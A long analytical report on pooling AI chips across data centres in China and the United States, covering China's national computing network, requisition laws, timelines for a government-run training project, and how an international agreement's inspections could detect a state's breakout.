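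China built data centres much faster than it connected them. By 2023 it had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). By late 2024 it had nearly 150 centres built specifically for AI, and nearly 400 more under construction or planned.

### Idle racks and rival provinces

Many of the new centres had few customers. Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper, described one that a western city had built more than 20 km outside town. According to ChinaTalk, its racks were less than half full and the servers in them ran at less than 30 per cent of capacity, so the centre was using less than 15 per cent of the computing it had room for. It still cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run.

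This was an extreme case, but other inland centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity in 2025, against a government target of at least 60. Competition between provinces was partly to blame. Local officials wanted investment and promotion, so they offered subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent whether or not anyone needed the computing. Shaanxi, which the programme had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. From 2023, provinces also gave companies vouchers towards the cost of computing, and the richer eastern cities drew customers away from the west by offering better ones. President Xi Jinping eventually asked party officials whether every province needed to develop AI and computing.

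The inland centres also had too few skilled staff. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5 per cent of China's data centre specialists worked in the north, east and south of the country. Some western hubs contained mostly ordinary processors, which are of little use for training AI models. A national total of data centres therefore overstates the computing power the government could pool for AI training.

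In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the three state telephone companies began planning a single service to sell the data centres' unused computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, citing Reuters, identifies two technical problems. Many centres in western China missed the government's target of a network delay of 20 milliseconds or less. Also, some centres used Nvidia chips with CUDA software while others used Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN software, so a program written for one would not run on the other without changes.

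The mix of chips is a more serious problem for training than the network delay. The 20-millisecond goal was meant for services such as financial trading, and a training run that updates its model every few seconds can easily tolerate longer delays. Bandwidth matters more than delay, and The Strategist notes that remote regions also lacked enough fibre to carry large volumes of data. Different chips could train one model together only with methods that let each site run its own software, and a Chinese pool would have more types of chip to reconcile than an American one.

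The NDRC tightened its reviews of new projects. Over about 18 months, local governments and companies cancelled more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in 2023. Beijing also barred new large data centres in cities where existing ones were less than half used. From November 2025, it supported subsidies of up to 50 per cent on electricity for centres that used Chinese chips.

Most reports of idle computing date from 2024 and 2025, and some of that capacity has probably been put to use since then. The official total has nearly tripled in a year, which suggests demand for the chips. In the development zone around Horinger, about 76 per cent of racks are reportedly in use. Any idle chips would still be useful to a government planning to pool them, since it could take them without shutting down anyone's services.

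### Why low use is a poor test of the policy

ChinaTalk argues that the slogan is misleading about where China's computing goes, and that the programme was always meant to add to the existing geography of the digital economy, not transform it. Only four of the eight hubs are remote. In a 2025 ranking of provinces by AI chips, Hebei came first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu. Each contains or borders one of the largest eastern cities. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia came fourth and fifth. Most of the growth has been on the outskirts of rich cities, as in other countries.

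If that is right, the policy was a way to place suitable work inland, and it can succeed without making all the centres behave like one computer. A video company in Shanghai can store its archive in Guizhou, and a laboratory in Beijing can generate synthetic training data in Inner Mongolia, without either centre synchronizing with another. This loose form of pooling needs only ordinary network links.

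This argument explains the slow links better than the empty racks. Even a centre that handles only separate jobs needs customers, and the planners had expected far more companies to send work west. But the reports of idle centres are weak evidence about whether China could use its best sites for a national AI project, because those sites have modern chips and are busy, unlike the speculative centre outside the western city.

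Geography would also help such a project. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that signals take no more than 5 milliseconds to travel between Inner Mongolia and Beijing. Two of the three largest known sites, Horinger and Ulanqab, are in Inner Mongolia, about 150 km apart. Joining them would take a much shorter cable than joining Colossus 2 to its nearest large neighbour in the United States.

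### The network in late 2026

The network gained political weight in April 2026, when a top-level decision made it one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that new guidelines from the central authorities again included building the network.

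By June 2026 China had more than 70 dedicated data routes between computing hubs and other important regions. The government had approved 17 regional nodes, where different operators' systems connect. The layout now consists of the eight original hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three zones where planners coordinate computing with electricity supply.

The plan to sell surplus computing has become a national service platform, which is gradually connecting the separate platforms of 31 provincial-level regions. China Daily reports that more than 10,000 companies use its marketplace, which offers over 2,000 products from more than 200 suppliers. A customer can rent computing without knowing which province it is in, and an operator with idle servers can find customers elsewhere.

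None of these figures measures the training of one model across several sites. A data route can carry files from a company to a rented server, and a node can let two operators exchange jobs and payments, but neither necessarily provides the bandwidth to synchronize a model every few seconds. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research institute under the industry ministry, said in September that attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies could find, schedule and use existing ones. Officials were still working on that problem more than four years after the programme began.

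The network's monitoring system may be its most useful part for a government that wants to pool chips quickly. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it could monitor computing nationwide in a coordinated way. If the system works as described, Beijing already knows roughly where the country's chips are and how busy they are, while the American government would first have to order companies to report this. Some chips could still be missing from the system. Possessing smuggled Nvidia chips breaks no Chinese law, but a company that has them might not want their location in a database that could leak to American investigators.

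The government also aims to expand the stock further, to 9,800 exaflops by 2030, which would be about 10 million H100e at 16 bits. That is about a third of what the United States may already have running.

### What the CENI research network has shown

China makes much more ambitious claims for a separate research network, the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), which took more than a decade to build and entered service in December 2025. It links 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical connections (Xinhua, *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission*, 2025). Researchers can run thousands of experiments on it at once, each on its own virtual network. CENI's designers want to guarantee how long data takes to arrive, which the ordinary internet cannot do. This would help synchronous training, in which every site has to wait for the slowest message.

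In its best-known test, researchers sent 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei, about 1,000 km away, in 1.6 hours. The average speed was:

72 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 seconds = 10^11 bits per second

This is a rate of 100 gigabits per second. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* gives the same figure and reports that each wavelength of light carries 100 gigabits per second, so the test filled about one wavelength. Doing so over such a distance is difficult because ordinary internet software slows down whenever it loses data, but 100 gigabits per second is not a large amount of bandwidth.

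Xinhua also reported that the same transfer would take 699 days over the traditional internet. That implies a speed of 9.5 megabits per second, about a sixth of a typical home connection's upload speed. The comparison makes CENI look 10,000 times faster than the internet, but a university with a good connection could have sent the data in a few days.

For frontier training, 100 gigabits per second is very little bandwidth. One full set of 16-bit updates for a trillion-parameter model would take 160 seconds to send. Epoch AI's fibre design needs 6 petabits per second to train a 72-trillion-parameter model, and a full set of updates for that model would take more than three hours to send at 100 gigabits per second.

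Liu Yunjie, a leading engineer on the project, told Xinhua that training a model with around 100 billion parameters across several regions takes more than 500,000 rounds, and that each round takes about 16 seconds on CENI. Sending one 16-bit adjustment for each of 100 billion parameters at 100 gigabits per second takes exactly 16 seconds. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Liu's figure comes from a calculation of the transfer time rather than from a complete training run. At 16 seconds each, 500,000 rounds would take 93 days. If the 16 seconds cover only the transfer, computation would add to that total, except where it overlaps with the transfer.

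### The claim of 98 per cent efficiency

Some outlets describe a network called the Future Network Test Facility as a giant computer. This is almost certainly CENI, because the reported length of fibre and number of cities match Xinhua's figures for CENI. Introl, a company that sells data centre services, calls it the world's largest distributed AI computing network in *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* and says it reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre.

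A result of 98 per cent is quite possible. Nvidia's run between Chicago and Virginia kept over 96 per cent of its single-site speed, and a smaller model, or one that the sites synchronized less often, could easily do better. But the percentage means little without the number of chips, the size of the model, the baseline and how often the sites exchanged adjustments. Two sites with a few hundred chips each could reach 98 per cent over a link that would be useless to a national project.

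"Efficiency" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the chips were busy 98 per cent of the time, or that the run processed data 98 per cent as fast as it would have in a single data centre. In either case, the finished model could still be worse if the sites synchronized rarely. Tom's Hardware concludes that CENI's claims rest on controlled demonstrations. These demonstrations are good evidence that China can build a well-managed long-distance network, but weak evidence that it has trained a large model on one.

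### One model on all of China's chips

If all 2.2 million H100e worked on one model for 100 days, at 16-bit speed and 30 per cent utilization, they could complete a run of:

2.2 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 14 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 3. Colossus 2 alone could do about half as much in the same number format, or roughly the same amount with 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's 910B and 910C chips do not support 8-bit arithmetic for this kind of training.

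Scaling down the American five-site ring suggests that synchronous training in such a run would need about 1 petabit per second on each connection, 10,000 times what CENI's test achieved. Much of the difference comes from the equipment rather than the fibre. With equipment like that in Epoch AI's design, 20 pairs of fibres would be enough, so China could reach this capacity on its main routes if it had spare fibres there and could make or buy the transceivers.

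With DiLoCo, on the same settings as for the American ring, each connection would need only about 150 gigabits per second, which two of CENI's channels could carry. The main limit would then be the number of sites rather than the network. If the chips were spread over 150 centres with one copy of the model each, Epoch AI's rule for adding replicas gives a penalty factor of about 2.7. The 2.2 million H100e would be equivalent to around 830,000 at a single site, less than Colossus 2 has today. The penalty would be larger with several hundred smaller centres.

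A Chinese project would therefore do better to train on its few largest sites. Horinger, Ulanqab and Wuhu, with perhaps 250,000 H100e in total, could complete a training run of about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, roughly one and a half times the compute used to train Grok 3. The two sites in Inner Mongolia could share one copy of the model over a short, fast link. Wuhu, about 1,200 km away, could train a second copy and occasionally exchange updates with them.

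The remaining chips could generate attempts for reinforcement learning, where the H20s' fast memory would make them more valuable than their arithmetic speed suggests. INTELLECT-2 used about four times as much computing power to generate attempts as to train on them. At that ratio, Horinger could train a model on attempts from about 320,000 H100e elsewhere. China's H20s amount to 224,000 H100e by arithmetic speed alone.

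### Powers to requisition computing

The Chinese government has clearer legal power to take private property than the American government. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 has a chapter on requisitioning civilian resources, which it defines broadly enough to cover equipment, facilities and premises that companies use for production or services. A data centre full of AI chips would almost certainly fit this definition.

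The government can use this power only after the state has decided on a general or partial mobilization, and only if the government's own reserves cannot meet its needs in time. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to mobilize and the president issues the order. The 2010 law allows mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. A 2020 revision of the separate National Defense Law added threats to the country's "development interests", a phrase vague enough to include losing a race in AI.

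Military units submit requests to the local government, which requisitions the property. Owners must accept the requisition. The law exempts homes, basic household goods, and institutions such as orphanages and nursing homes, but not technology companies. The government must return the property after use and compensate the owner for damage and direct economic losses. A cloud company that permanently lost its customers might receive less than an American one could claim under the *Kimball Laundry* ruling, because lost future business is harder to classify as a direct loss.

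The same law requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, with some exceptions, to perform defence service during a mobilization. That service includes supporting the armed forces, so the government could argue that it covers engineers who run a cluster for the military. As with American conscripts, the government could make them come to work but could not easily make them work well. The law also lets the state take control of telecommunications and information networks, which would give it the cables between the sites.

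The Chinese government is not publicly known to have used this law to requisition AI chips or data centres. It has not announced any mobilization under the law since 2010, so the law's terms for compensation and its treatment of large private companies remain untested.

Requisition under other Chinese laws has been common in emergencies, but local governments can misuse it. In February 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the city of Dali in Yunnan seized a shipment of surgical masks on its way to Chongqing. Higher authorities made Dali return them and punished the officials responsible. Provinces that competed to build data centres might try just as hard to keep the chips, particularly since the mobilization law relies on local governments to carry out requisitions.

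Beijing may be able to pool private chips without formally requisitioning them. It controls the state telecom companies, approves large data centre projects and has repeatedly changed what private companies do without taking their property. For example, after the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI notes, although Chinese companies had been buying it in large numbers. An instruction to lend half of a cluster to a national project would burden a company more than a limit on new imports, but few Chinese executives would expect to win a lawsuit against it. Beijing has had less success directing its own provinces. It wanted a coordinated system of data centres but got hundreds of overlapping projects, many of which it later had to stop.

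### The merger of Chinese developers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), describes a much faster consolidation. In mid-2026, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its leader decides to nationalize AI research. The companies start sharing information at once. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by a fictional company called DeepCent, and pool their methods, data and chips. The group soon uses almost half of the country's AI computing power. More than 80 per cent of new chips go to a huge data centre that the government builds next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

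The estimate of China's total has proved fairly accurate. Zakaria's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is 14 per cent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, or 9 per cent without rented chips. There has been no public sign of the merger, and China's largest known sites are far smaller than the scenario's. Half of the country's chips in mid-2026 would have been about 1.1 million H100e, almost exactly what Colossus 2 has at one site.

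AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains the reasoning behind the scenario's merger. It estimates that DeepSeek, then the best-known Chinese developer, had barely 1 per cent of the world's AI computing, while China as a whole had about 15 per cent, and it assumes that a national project would get 10 of those 15 points. The leading American company would have 15 to 20 per cent of the world total without any merger, so China could come close to the leader with only a fifth of America's chips.

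A merger on those terms would multiply DeepSeek's computing power by about ten, whereas merging all American chips around OpenAI would multiply OpenAI's by four to seven. The gain over China's best-resourced developer would be smaller, because companies such as ByteDance probably have far more chips than DeepSeek. Even so, pooling chips could help China more than the United States, where the leading developers are already much larger.

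The paper assumes that China would pool its chips quickly, starting in 2026 and almost finishing by 2027, and describes this assumption as generous to China. The history of the national network suggests that it is. But a merger of developers could go much faster than the network, because it would need cooperation from only a few large companies and the owners of the best sites, while the network has to serve thousands of customers through the systems of 31 regions.

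The number of chips is a bigger problem for the scenario, which assumes the project has a tenth of the world total. That would be 5 million H100e if the total reaches 50 million at the end of 2026, while China may have about 3 million inside its borders. The project could reach a tenth only if it included chips abroad that Beijing does not control, or if smuggling is near the top of the estimated range.

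Sending new chips to one place would avoid having to link old sites. Zakaria counted 650,000 Ascend 910C chips, and Cottier and Bye give total sales of 907,000 by the end of March 2026. If the difference of 257,000 is about one quarter's sales, 80 per cent of those chips would come to roughly 155,000 H100e, almost twice what Horinger has. Four such quarters would give a single site more than half of Colossus 2's present computing. The site would need about 1.3 GW for its servers, and buildings to house them. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation.

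## How long pooling would take and what an AI agreement could see

A government that pools existing chips avoids the wait for a new cluster. xAI built Colossus in just over four months, and Berg and Ho note that finishing a similar project in 16 months would normally count as very impressive. Installing chips in a finished building is quicker. Epoch AI reports that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to do this in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Pooling also takes time, and if it took much more than four months, a government with enough new chips and spare power might do just as well to build a new cluster.

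### From the order to the first day of training

A company has up to 15 working days, or three weeks, to accept or reject a priority order under the Defense Production Act. A seizure could take effect the day the government ordered it, but the owners would probably sue. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after he seized the steel mills.

The existing customers then have to leave. The best guide to how long this takes is Anthropic's move into Colossus 1. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* (Anthropic, May 2026) announced that Anthropic would get the site's entire capacity, over 220,000 GPUs, "within the month". That is close to a best case, because the owner wanted the deal and Claude already ran on Nvidia chips. Colossus 2 has almost four times as much computing power, and some of it may also be serving outside customers. *Beyond rockets and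 satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic has contracted for roughly 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites and Google for 110,000. Either side can reportedly leave these contracts with 90 days' notice, which suggests how long a large customer might need to find other chips.

While the customers move out, the government can hire staff and engineers can adapt the training software on a few test machines. Developers rarely publish how long it takes to prepare their software for another company's cluster. SpaceXAI's experience shows that even a single owner can fail to join its own sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company ran into network delays, ageing equipment and a mixture of Nvidia chip generations when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses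 more than 10 miles away. The company had originally planned to train on all three campuses as one cluster, according to Asianet Newsable.

The delays probably came from the old equipment, or from dividing the model in a way that needed constant exchanges of data. Distance alone cannot explain them, because light travels through 10 miles of optical fiber and back in about 0.16 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the delay in Nvidia's successful run between Chicago and Virginia. A government would inherit similarly old equipment at some of the sites it took over, along with engineers who had never worked together.

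New fibre and its equipment can take more than a year to put in place. If the sites synchronize rarely, they can use existing cables and start much sooner, though they waste some computing. Trial runs are harder to speed up because they need working sites, and the final run has to wait for the trial results.

Training itself usually takes weeks or months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about two months. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller model whose pretraining took 23 days on up to 512 GPUs. Two later stages took 20 hours and seven days, which would add about a third to the pretraining time if they ran one after another. Berg and Ho assume 100 days for a national project.

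### Three sites or every chip

Suppose the American government takes over the three largest sites with compatible chips: Colossus 2 in Memphis, Abilene and Microsoft's Atlanta site. Together they have about 2.9 million H100e, all in Nvidia chips. Alternatively, the government could train on all of the roughly 28 million H100e that may be running in the country. The table gives the days on which each step of the two projects might begin and end, assuming neither waits for new fibre.

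| Step | Three sites | Every chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | 0–21 | 0–60 | Deadline for priority orders; Truman's steel case |
| Clearing customers | 21–51 | 60–150 | Anthropic's move into Colossus 1; 90 days' notice |
| Securing staff | 0–51 | 0–150 | Assumed |
| Adapting software | 0–60 | 0–180 | Assumed |
| Setting up links | 21–60 | 60–180 | Assumed, using existing cables |
| Trial runs | 60–90 | 180–270 | Assumed |
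| Training | 90–190 | 270–370 | Berg and Ho's 100 days |

The first five steps overlap, but the trials and the final run follow one after the other. The schedule for three sites assumes that no court intervenes. It also assumes that the developer in charge has already completed a run at least a tenth as large as the final one, and so needs only a month to test the sites together.

The larger project takes longer at almost every step. The government would have to force companies to give up chips they had never rented out, and displaced cloud customers would have no other provider to switch to. Engineers would also have to make different types of chips work together. Because the final run would be so large, the schedule includes a three-month trial at an intermediate size.

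Both projects lose some computing power by training separate copies of the model. Under Epoch AI's rule for adding replicas, the smaller pool, training three copies, would be equivalent to about 2.3 million H100e at a single site. The larger pool, training 100 copies, would be equivalent to about 11.7 million, or five times as much. The larger pool's figure is on the high side, because engineers would have to combine many small sites to train each copy.

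At 8-bit speed and 30 per cent utilization, the three sites would finish a run equivalent to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP on day 190. The larger pool could do the same run in 20 days, but it would not start until day 270, so it would finish 100 days later.

For a longer run, the larger pool eventually catches up. If it is r times as fast, the time that the three sites have been training when this happens is:

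head start × r ÷ (r − 1) = 180 × 5 ÷ 4 = 225 days

The smaller pool therefore finishes first on any run of up to about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The size of the larger pool makes little difference. Even with unlimited chips, the larger pool would finish later on any run that the three sites could complete in 180 days, because it would still be preparing.

The length of the head start matters much more, and estimates of it rest largely on assumptions. For a 100-day run, the three sites finish first only if the larger pool needs at least 80 extra days to prepare. If the government had already solved the problem of mixed chips, the larger pool could finish first.

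A single site could be faster still for a small enough run. If Colossus 2 needed no joint testing and started on day 60, it would finish before the three-site pool on runs of up to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still eight times the computing used for Grok 3.

The government could also start at the three sites and add others as they became ready, which Decoupled DiLoCo allows. The larger pool would eventually complete a run five times the size of the three sites' run, but someone watching for the first dangerous model would have more reason to worry about the few largest sites.

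### The effect on breakout time

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under such an agreement, the number of chips in a country is a poor measure of its breakout time. In the example, none of the 28 million H100e are used for the final model in the first 90 days. If the government then used only the three sites until the rest were ready, about a tenth of the H100e would be used for it from day 90 to day 270.

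However, a short breakout may not require pooling. A willing developer could resume training on clusters it already uses, without a legal order or unfamiliar software. It could also start from an existing model. The draft limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, partly because many people already have copies of them. A state that ignored this limit could skip pretraining and begin with reinforcement learning.

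A state also wouldn't need to pool chips to break the draft's main limit, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100e could do that many operations in about a tenth of a day, at 8-bit speed and 50 per cent utilization. A real run would probably take longer, because the model's updates must happen one after another. Still, any of the largest American sites could break the limit alone. Pooling would determine how far beyond today's models a state could get before others stopped it.

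A state could shorten the delay by preparing while the agreement was in force. If companies had signed standing contracts, engineers had tested common software in regular exercises and suitable fibre joined the three sites, the only delay left might be the month needed to clear customers. Training could then start around day 30 and finish around day 130. Other countries would struggle to tell whether such preparations were meant for a breakout. The proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve, for example, would have needed similar agreements and exercises for civilian emergencies, and companies already build long-distance fibre for commercial reasons.

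Saving 60 days could substantially increase the monitoring needed to deter a breakout. In Gan's model, that monitoring is inversely proportional to the time a follower would take to catch up with the leader. Gan's main example has a follower that needs 12 months to catch up. One that is six months behind but has as much computing as the leader needs only 4.4, which multiplies the necessary monitoring by about 2.7. If preparing a pool added two months to the 4.4, a state that prepared in advance would raise the monitoring needed by about 45 per cent.

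Cheaper monitoring could make up for this. If monitoring costs half what the main example assumes, the minimum catch-up time needed to start an agreement falls to 3.45 months. These near equals could then reach an agreement even without the extra two months.

### Registering and gathering chips under the 2025 draft

The draft would give each country 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100e into facilities it had declared to a new international body. A register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, they would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

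Most of the computing power would stay where it is. Large data centres could stay privately owned if their owners accepted continuous monitoring, at first by on-site inspectors. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100e would have to move them into larger facilities but could keep using them remotely. Under the timetable in an appendix, monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100e and by day 10 for those above 1,000. The smallest clusters could take two years, much longer than the 120 days in the agreement itself.

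Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips would "limit breakout potential", because other countries could watch and disable them more easily. But it would also complete part of the pooling in advance. The American government would get a list of the country's chips, which it now lacks, and chips from small clusters that are almost useless for a large training run would already be in bigger buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest the United States could centralize chips through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. If Congress passed a new requisition law for this, a later government might be able to use it for a breakout.

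Gathering chips probably adds little danger of seizure in the first months, since a government in a hurry would start with sites that are already large. The main change at those sites would be the arrival of foreign inspectors, who could see a takeover as it happened. So gathering chips should help inspectors more than it helps the host government, provided that the other countries can respond once they learn of a takeover.

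One way to respond is to cut the power, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that centralization lets an operator do this to every chip in a facility from a single point. It finds that if an agreement has to restrict much smaller amounts of computing, controlling chips at monitored facilities remains feasible but finding undeclared chips becomes intractable. But a central power switch would not stop the host government, which would control it after seizing the building.

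The draft's remote shutdown provisions have a similar weakness. They would let an Executive Council disable chips if inspectors could not verify how a country was using them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and could act only by consensus, so either could block a decision against itself. Challenge inspections of suspicious sites would also need the council's consensus, although a country would have to grant access within 24 hours once the council agreed.

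Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they leave out of the draft. The two countries could install mutual kill switches that would let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. They could also require chips to have licences that several countries must keep renewing, or put important data centres in third countries. These measures would work against a host government because it could not cancel them alone. They would also require each country to trust its rival not to shut down its AI services without good reason.

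Physical limits on the clusters might be easier to accept. The draft would allow inspectors to restrict the bandwidth between chips so that the chips could run finished models but not train large new ones. A host government would have to replace or reconfigure the network in front of the inspectors' cameras before it could use such a site for training. This could add weeks or months to the time needed to set up links. The draft would also allow annual limits on chip production, to keep countries from stockpiling chips for a later breakout.

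A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters to facilities approved by the council or make them permanently unusable. A government determined to break out could ignore this rule. In the example, the three sites would finish their run in little more than half the notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

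Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that letting chips exist makes breakout time too short. If countries dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the AI services that the agreement permits. They prefer to keep the chips, and are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough. However, if other countries took six months to agree on a response, the three-site project could finish its training run by about then.

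### What people outside would notice

A state can take over a data centre without moving its chips, so the draft's rule on transfers would not reveal the takeover. The register might not reveal it in time either, because the next update could be 90 days away, but other signs would appear sooner.

Customers would be among the first to notice. Before its deal with SpaceX, Anthropic had so little spare computing capacity that it imposed "aggressive rate caps", according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). It relaxed several limits on the day it announced the deal. A sudden loss of chips could tighten those limits just as quickly, and millions of users would notice. Pooling would also affect GPU rental prices. Epoch AI links a rise of about 30 per cent in these prices during 2026 to rapid buying by OpenAI and Anthropic.

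Each of these signs has innocent explanations, as the shortage at Anthropic shows. A rival government would have more reason for suspicion if several companies cut their services in the same week, especially if they all lost capacity at the largest sites.

Inspectors inside the data centres would have better evidence. Demand for finished models rises and falls with users' working day, whereas a large training run keeps its chips busy around the clock. Training also requires much more bandwidth between chips. Measurements of power and network traffic could therefore show a change of workload within days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and rates this highly feasible within two years. It adds that countries might also want to monitor network traffic jointly, mainly to stop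 anyone moving a model's parameters improperly. The same monitoring could reveal that two sites had begun exchanging updates.

The people involved may be as easy to track as the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. The draft agreement would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they worked, and would protect anyone who reported violations. If a few dozen leading engineers moved from rival companies to one project within a month, their colleagues would probably talk about it.

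New fibre is visible, but it is a less useful warning sign. A project that synchronizes rarely may not need any, and companies are buying so much that one more route would hardly stand out. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research company, as saying Microsoft alone had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies.

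Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate AI computing, told Transformer that fears that distributed training could go unnoticed were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several sites, so governments have few owners to watch. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' computing use and network traffic. Combining many small sites for pretraining would require large fibre projects, which are easy to track.

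Their argument is about private developers and the governments that regulate them. It applies less well when the government is pooling the chips, because the companies' records would go to the state that was breaking the agreement, not to its rival. Foreign governments would have to rely on inspectors, satellites, informants and publicly visible signs. Because the chips have few owners, those governments would still know which sites and companies to watch.

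Reinforcement learning, however, could remove many of these signs, because a state could use it to improve an existing model without large sites or new fibre. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effect of the new methods was highly uncertain. Developers have since come to rely on them much more, so a lack of new fibre is now weaker evidence that a country is keeping to an agreement.

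Other governments would probably notice a large pretraining run in time to respond. In the three-site example, even without inspectors, they should see that something is wrong by day 51, when the last customers lose service. That would leave about 140 days before the run finished, or about 100 if the state had prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning on an existing model gives less warning, because the model could become more capable within weeks and the state could use each improved version while training continued.
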